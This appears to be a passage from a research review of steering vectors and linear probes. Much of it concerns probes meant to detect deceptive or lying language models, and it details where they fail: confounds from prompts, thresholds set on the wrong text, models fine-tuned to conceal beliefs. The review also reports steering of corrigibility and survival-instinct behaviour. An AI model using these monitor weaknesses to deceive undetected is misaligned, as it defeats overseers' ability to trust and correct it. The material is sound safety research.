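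Im and Li also prove that the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between each steered negative example and its positive partner. The proof takes the pairs as given, so if every pair has a difference of (1, 2), the optimal vector is also (1, 2), including the part that comes from topic.

### Topic skew and projection

In the experiment at the start of the report, most of the training examples came from a single topic. The experiment also tested whether a method could remove this kind of confound without the confound being specified. The concepts came from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

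The plain vector was the concept's average minus the average over all concepts. The other method, contrastive covariance steering, filtered this vector through a subspace. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Vector | Balanced topics | Skewed topics | Cosine with topic when skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered on the general average | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
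| Contrastive covariance subspace | About 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Topic removed using the true topic labels | Not applicable | 0.583 | 0 |

Centering on the general average offers little protection here because that average covers many topics while the target examples mostly cover one.

The filter compares how widely activations scatter around the general average. Let S_target be the scatter matrix of the target examples and S_other the average scatter matrix of the other concepts. The method keeps the leading eigenvectors of

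A = S_target − r · S_other

where r sets how strongly to penalize variation that other concepts also show. It then projects the original vector onto those directions.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the target examples have a variance of 0.2 around their own mean along the concept and 0.5 along the topic. The other concepts' examples are centered on the general average, with a variance of 0.2 along the concept and 3 along the topic, which is high because they cover many topics. With r = 3, keeping one direction raises the vector's cosine with the concept from 0.45 to 0.95. If the other concepts' topic variance were only 0.1, the cosine would be 0.41, slightly worse than with no projection, so the filter can detect a confound only if it varies among the comparison concepts.

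The test used ten concepts and one deliberately large confound, so it doesn't show how well the filter handles subtler confounds. The filter also helped on ordinary data, raising the AxBench score of the usual mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points across three models. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher still.

### A "reasoning" vector that changed the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, had Llama 3.2 1B decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment", so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong and made no other mistakes. It correctly accepted that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also accepted that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice".

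To capture successful reasoning, researchers built a steering vector from problems the model had solved, using problems it had failed as the baseline. But every solved problem was an entailment and every failed problem was a contradiction, so the two sets also differed in their correct labels.

When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. They then applied it to 500 entailment problems, where the unsteered model was 99.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the steered model labeled 298 of them contradictions. A vector from the first principal component had nearly the same effect, reducing accuracy to 44.2%.

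Two further tests indicate that the vector acted on the label rather than the reasoning. Steering only the final label token still gave 100% recovery on contradictions, while steering only the written reasoning that preceded the label gave none. Adding a constant directly to the label's logit produced the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 problems each.

The study is less clear about whether the vector could have worked at a lower strength. The text describes no strength that fixes contradictions without damaging entailments, but the results table shows 100% accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths of 0.25 to 1, with the vector always on. The damage appears only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. The vector's sign is also puzzling, because subtracting failed problems from solved ones should give a direction from contradictions toward entailments,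 yet the vector made the model say "contradiction". The evidence from the transfer test comes mainly from this one small model, since the other model tested solved only 45% of the entailment problems to begin with.

Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the solved and failed problems by label. In principle, this would cancel the label's effect on the steering vector, but it is impossible if the model never solves a contradiction problem. A developer would first have to get correct answers to those problems another way, such as with a different prompt.

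### Correctness or probability?

A capable model also tends to assign correct answers a high probability, so a vector from wrong to correct answers may encode the model's confidence as well as correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* by separating the two properties. They define an *answer basin* as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability.

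Each vector was the average correct-minus-wrong difference over 80 pairs of answers. The model gave more probability to the correct answer in one condition and to the wrong answer in the other. The labels meant the same thing in both conditions, but the vectors pointed in opposing directions in a two-dimensional projection. This happened in two models on tests of science knowledge, social bias and safety.

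The vectors are roughly c + p and c − p, where c stands for correctness and p for probability. If they pointed in opposite directions, p would be much larger than c, but the projection alone cannot establish this. Principal component analysis fits the projection to both sets of differences at once, so it favors directions in which the sets differ. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but a projection that emphasized the second coordinate would make them look opposed. The cosine similarity in the full activation space would be a better measure, and averaging the two vectors would cancel p and show how much of c is left.

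A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues built vectors for Gemma 3 4B only from questions where the correct answer was also the more likely one, then applied them to new questions about social bias and safety. Steering raised the log-probability of whichever answer was already more likely by more than it raised the other's, even when the more likely answer was wrong.

In the source questions, the correct answer was always the one the model rated more probable, so the vector could not separate correctness from probability. An ordinary dataset would contain some questions that the model gets wrong, which should weaken this confound but probably not remove it. The experiment covers one model and measures changes in log-probability, not how often the final answer changed. Even so, it identifies a practical risk that vectors meant to make models more truthful could strengthen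 their confident mistakes.

### What balancing can fix

The most direct remedy is to make the two sides differ only in the wanted property. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs that differ in a single word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects per concept. This works well when one word expresses the concept, but a trait like honesty usually changes much more of the response.

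In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automate the matching for pairs of related words. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they give the model two lists of clues. Both lists include "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and "account" and the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". They discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens and remove clues that give the answer away. About a quarter of the original pairs pass all the filters.

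On Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors scored 0.66 out of 2 on sentences that suggested the original word and 0.18 on unrelated sentences. The low score on unrelated sentences is good evidence that a vector does not push toward its target everywhere. The 0.66 score suggests that precise vectors can still be fairly weak.

Balancing a confound across the contrast examples removes it from the average vector, but the vector's effect can still depend on that confound. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models. They randomized whether "A" or "B" marked the positive answer, so the letters canceled out in the average. Many vectors still worked better when the positive answer had a particular letter, and the preferred letter varied between datasets. For several datasets,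 the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs, which an average score would not show.

If the direction of a confound is known, developers can subtract it from the vector. With u as a unit vector in that direction, the corrected vector is

v − (v · u) · u

In the two-dimensional example, this turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). It works less well when the concept and the confound overlap. If the concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, the subtraction also removes 36% of the concept's squared length.

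### Tests that can expose a confound

A useful transfer test changes how the concept relates to the suspected confound. The entailment problems did this for the label, and questions where the model favored the wrong answer did it for probability. Testing on more questions of the original kind would have missed both confounds. Tan and colleagues also moved vectors between different system and user prompts. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new one, though less well on average.

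A random direction of the same length is a weaker control, because it only tests whether any vector of that size would change the output. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), random directions moved behavior scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, so the much larger effects of real vectors did not come from disturbing the activations alone. But a vector that mostly encodes topic would also pass this test easily, because it too differs from a random direction. A vector for the suspected confound is a better comparison, as Yuan and Vlachos showed by shifting the label's logit directly.

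Measurement choices can also produce an apparent effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared vectors for 24 concepts, each with neutral sentences as the baseline, across models of different sizes. At first, steering appeared to change with model size. The trend was no longer significant once the researchers held the metric and concepts fixed but varied how they normalized the activations and chose the layer.

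### Where steering works

Despite these problems, simple contrasts often produce useful vectors. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B on held-out questions and measured the average probability the model gave to the answer that matched each behavior.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
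| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sycophancy was an exception, since adding its vector slightly lowered the score. The vectors also changed open-ended answers, which have no letter to choose, so they must have carried more than a preference for "A" or "B". For corrigibility, steering also added to the effect of an instruction in the prompt, raising the probability from 0.79 to 0.93.

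A general-text baseline can help in practice too. Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, subtracting the general-text average raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, but it did not help at every layer.

*Persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same approach to character traits. They come from contrasting responses written under instructions to show a trait with responses written under instructions to avoid it. Developers can use the resulting direction to monitor the trait or change it. Results for the Big Five personality traits in the contrastive covariance study suggest that a simple contrast works well for such traits. A plain mean difference raised the average trait score from 61–68 to 75–77 across three models. Prompting did better on one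 model, equally well on another and worse on the third. Filtering the vectors raised their scores further, to 82–86.

In the largest of these surveys, Ong and colleagues built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviors, from concision to refusal, and tested them on three models. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the target behavior in the intended direction. But in 33–50% of the tested pairs of behaviors, steering one also changed the other.

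Better contrast examples would probably prevent some of these side effects, but not all. Among pairs of behaviors that affected each other, 18–26% did so in opposite ways. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Directions that two vectors share can't fully explain this asymmetry, because the cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Much of the variation must therefore depend on how the model processes a vector after the developer adds it.

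## What does a probe learn from the negative examples it is given?

A probe learns from the same kind of contrast examples as a steering vector, but it reads activations instead of changing them. For an activation h, a linear probe computes a score

s = w · h + b

and treats σ(s) as the probability that the property is present. Logistic regression, the usual training method, chooses w and b to minimize −log σ(s) on the positive examples and −log(1 − σ(s)) on the negative ones. Like a steering vector, the probe can pick up any feature that differs between the two sides. A probe that separates deceptive responses from responses given under an instruction to be honest can therefore learn a different concept from one that separates deceptive responses from ordinary text.

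To use a probe as an alarm, developers also need a threshold. They often set it so that only 1% of some harmless text scores above it, which makes that text a second baseline. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the probe tends to score negatives above positives.

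### The same deceptive responses against two baselines

Suppose activations have one dimension for deception and one for role-play. Deceptive responses center on (3, 3), honest role-play on (0, 3) and ordinary text on (0, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions.

The probe learns the direction (1, 0) when the negatives are honest role-play, and its boundary lies where deception equals 1.5. When the negatives are ordinary text, it learns (1, 1), and its boundary lies where the two features add up to 3. Honest role-play lies on this boundary, so the probe flags half of it. The table shows the results when the developer instead sets the threshold for 1% false alarms.

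| Negatives in training | Text used to set the threshold | Deceptive responses flagged | Honest role-play flagged | Ordinary text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest role-play | Either | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary text | Ordinary text | 97% | 42% | 1% |
| Ordinary text | Honest role-play | 42% | 1% | Almost none |

The second probe would score higher on a test of deceptive responses and ordinary text, with an AUROC of 0.999 against 0.983, but the test would not show the false alarms on role-play.

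### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced a probe-training design that many later studies reuse. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training pair contains the same factual statement as the model's response, once after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens of each response, so one might stop at "The blue whale is the", which could still end truthfully or falsely. They then train a logistic regression on the activations of the remaining response tokens.

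A mask keeps the system prompt's own tokens out of the probe's input. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that these tokens contain the label, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the word "deceptive". In their example pair, the mask leaves 7 of 56 tokens.

Masking doesn't remove the instruction's influence. The remaining tokens are identical in both halves of each pair, so their activations can differ only because the model's attention carries information forward from the prompt. That information may include an intention to deceive, but it may also include the fact that the prompt asked for deception, and the pairs alone are not enough to separate the two.

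### How much does the choice of pair matter?

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 23 pairs from a taxonomy of deception. Sixteen covered types such as bluffing and concealment, and seven were controls for harmless behavior. Another 34 pairs varied only the framing, for example by describing honesty as an identity or as a role. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of pair explained 71.0%.

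They conclude that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent instead of content. The small effect of the facts is weak evidence for this, because both halves of a pair contain the same fact and most of its influence should cancel. The remaining difference could reflect deceptive intent or some other effect of the prompt.

The next table gives the average AUROC over ten deception datasets.

| Pair used to train the probe | Average AUROC |
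|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie. The default probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe trained on a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies did not.

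Choosing the best pair after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. But when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 pairs on half of a dataset, that pair also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. At least part of the gain should therefore carry over to new examples from the same dataset.

### A threshold from the wrong text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting 96% of deceptive role-playing responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reproduced this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled, although an alarm depends on a response's average score. When the threshold was set using whole responses, detection fell to 73.2%.

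Pooling tokens across responses can set the threshold too low when short responses score highly. If 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each and two high-scoring ones have 5 tokens each, those two make up 2% of the responses but only 0.1% of the tokens.

Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on models fine-tuned to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They compared the instructed-pair probe with their own "did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to that follow-up question. Each probe's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of responses in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly.

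| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Both probes had the same median AUROC on trained liars, so the gap in balanced accuracy probably comes largely from the thresholds. The follow-up probe may have an advantage here because Cooney and colleagues added the same question to its Alpaca comparison text, which made that text more like the test.

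A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. At a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even a 1% rate is high for long tasks, because 39% of harmless 50-turn runs would trigger at least one alarm if errors were independent.

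### When both answers share a prompt

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether probes react to false answers or to the prompts that usually accompany them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. They first scored each answer after its own prompt, then scored both answers after the character's prompt.

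A separate test used responses in which truth and compliance conflict. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Contrast used in training | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
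| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on contrasts in which the prompt predicted the label, and they failed when it stopped predicting the label. The next two were trained on contrasts without that cue, and their results barely changed. All four still gave higher truthfulness scores to compliant wrong answers than to noncompliant right ones.

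The contrast doesn't fully explain the results. An older probe was built from nearly the same instructed pairs but used a principal component instead of logistic regression, and its score fell only from 0.921 to 0.824 with a shared prompt.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. A third of its training examples include an instruction to answer wrongly, but the labels still follow the facts, so compliance no longer correlates with truth. Because the training data targeted that confound, the probe's persona results are better evidence that the new contrast helps than its perfect compliance score. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the study's confound tests but scored 0.171 with a shared prompt.

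Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood spoken in character as a lie, because users may read it either way. A developer who doesn't want fiction flagged would need to include such responses among the negative examples, which would produce a different probe.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Deployed models may deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared prompts that told Llama 3.1 70B to deceive with prompts that only gave it an incentive to do so.

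| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so they overlapped only partly. Probes that also classified the type of deception transferred much worse. After training on instructed examples, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although they labeled 99.5% of honest answers correctly.

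Spontaneous examples thus made better training data, possibly because they leave subtler traces in the activations. Luikham also suggests that their noisier labels, which came from a language-model judge, may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. The experiment covers only one model and cannot separate these explanations.

### From reading to steering

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B using 306 masked pairs, in which the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers but different system prompts. Three probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs of the same kind, and four scored above 0.95 on new scenarios with the same structure. But when the prompt was the same and only the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

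This pattern suggests that the probe may have learned what the prompt implies instead of whether an answer is a lie. Model size may matter too, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 0.964 on the same role-playing data with a 70-billion-parameter model.

The same study shows how negatives can rule out a shortcut. For sycophancy, 29% of the negatives were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The best probe reached 0.976 on familiar topics, well above that, but 0.879 on arithmetic. If the arithmetic data had the same share of honest agreement, most of that score could come from detecting agreement.

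Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model with their directions and measured how far each one moved the model's judgment of whether an honest transcript was deceptive, on a scale where 1 is the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. At strength 2 on familiar data, the mean-difference direction moved it by 1.53 and the logistic regression direction by 0.13. Logistic regression gives less weight to dimensions with high unrelated variation. If two classes differ by (1, 1) but the second dimension has nine times the variance, the best separating direction is roughly (1, 0.11), which leaves out most of the difference in the second dimension.

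Out of distribution, steering with any of the deception directions hardly changed what the model wrote, and a judge's deception scores moved by at most 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Luikham's vectors had much larger effects. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction was more effective.

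The mask may be one reason for the difference. Luikham's most effective vectors came from the last token of the prompt, which Bajwa and Poesio exclude. Yet a probe at that token detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. The token positions that work best for detecting deception may therefore work poorly for building steering vectors, although the two studies also used models of very different sizes.

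### Contrast without labels

An earlier line of work tried to find what a model knows without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and subtracts the average activation of each group to remove the effect of the word itself. A linear probe then gives the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimizes

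(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

Across five models and ten datasets, the label-free probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after calibration, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the label-free probe was still 83.8% accurate.

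A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out knowledge. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. If the probe sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when the property holds, and reverses them when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero, whatever the true answer.

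The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added a sentence to each film review stating the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. One statement in every pair now agreed with Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompts ended with "Banana" or "Shed", the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and in many runs they identified the added word perfectly.

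Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why the probe learns prominent features. The second term of the loss favors directions along which activations vary a lot. Removing it cut accuracy on Amazon reviews from 93% to 67%, so the method depends on this preference even when it works. Accuracy was 99% on simple statements about cities but 54% on a textual entailment dataset, and the method was unreliable where the pairs did not isolate a single feature. Their reformulation finds directions along which the two statements cancel relative to the overall variation. It performs about as well and no longer depends on random starting weights, but it still needs pairs that isolate a single feature.

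One attempted fix, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), normalizes groups of similar activations separately to remove distracting features. Newer label-free methods have also outperformed the original method, contrast-consistent search. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that searches for mutually consistent labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search.

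In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods, as well as probes trained on easier labeled questions, and found none reliable on data with distractions such as a character's endorsement or extra punctuation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions from contrast-consistent search often classify even generic facts worse than chance in long conversations.

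### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing its training task instead of reading a property that the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task, in which they gave every word a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

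On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network could have learned nearly any labeling of the words.

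*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy is therefore pure memorization, and the task does not much resemble real language.

Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This goes too far for deception probes, because a probe that detects an instruction to deceive would fail on random labels and so look selective, even though it had learned a confound.

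A control that preserves a suspected confound can test whether a probe has learned anything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning let it answer correctly when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might learn only position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. A similar control for a deception probe could shuffle labels among responses to the same prompt.

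### Is a narrow probe good enough?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should match each probe to a specific threat instead of looking for a universal deception detector. A probe that recognizes only concealment can be useful if concealment is the main worry. When they built a test set for each of their 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the default probe on 12 sets but ranked among the top three probes on only 8. Probes trained directly on part of a dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten original datasets. These scores are an optimistic upper bound because a random split leaves the same confounds in the training and test data.

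More varied pairs do not make up for a poor match. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the varied pairs from an earlier study and tested them on many kinds of prompted lie. Median balanced accuracy over 31 models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the original pairs.

Developers who use several narrow probes also have to control the combined false-alarm rate. Sixteen independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 15% of harmless responses. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes respond to the same examples, but that overlap also means each probe adds less coverage than its name suggests.

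Narrow probes are easiest to justify when developers know the threat and have realistic examples of both the deception and the harmless behavior that most resembles it. They can then use that harmless behavior both as negative examples and to set the threshold. The case for narrow probes is weakest when a model has learned to hide a goal nobody anticipated, because developers have no matching contrast to train on. Cooney and colleagues think probes could plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, where a moderate signal is enough, but are far from able to support confident claims about what a model believes.
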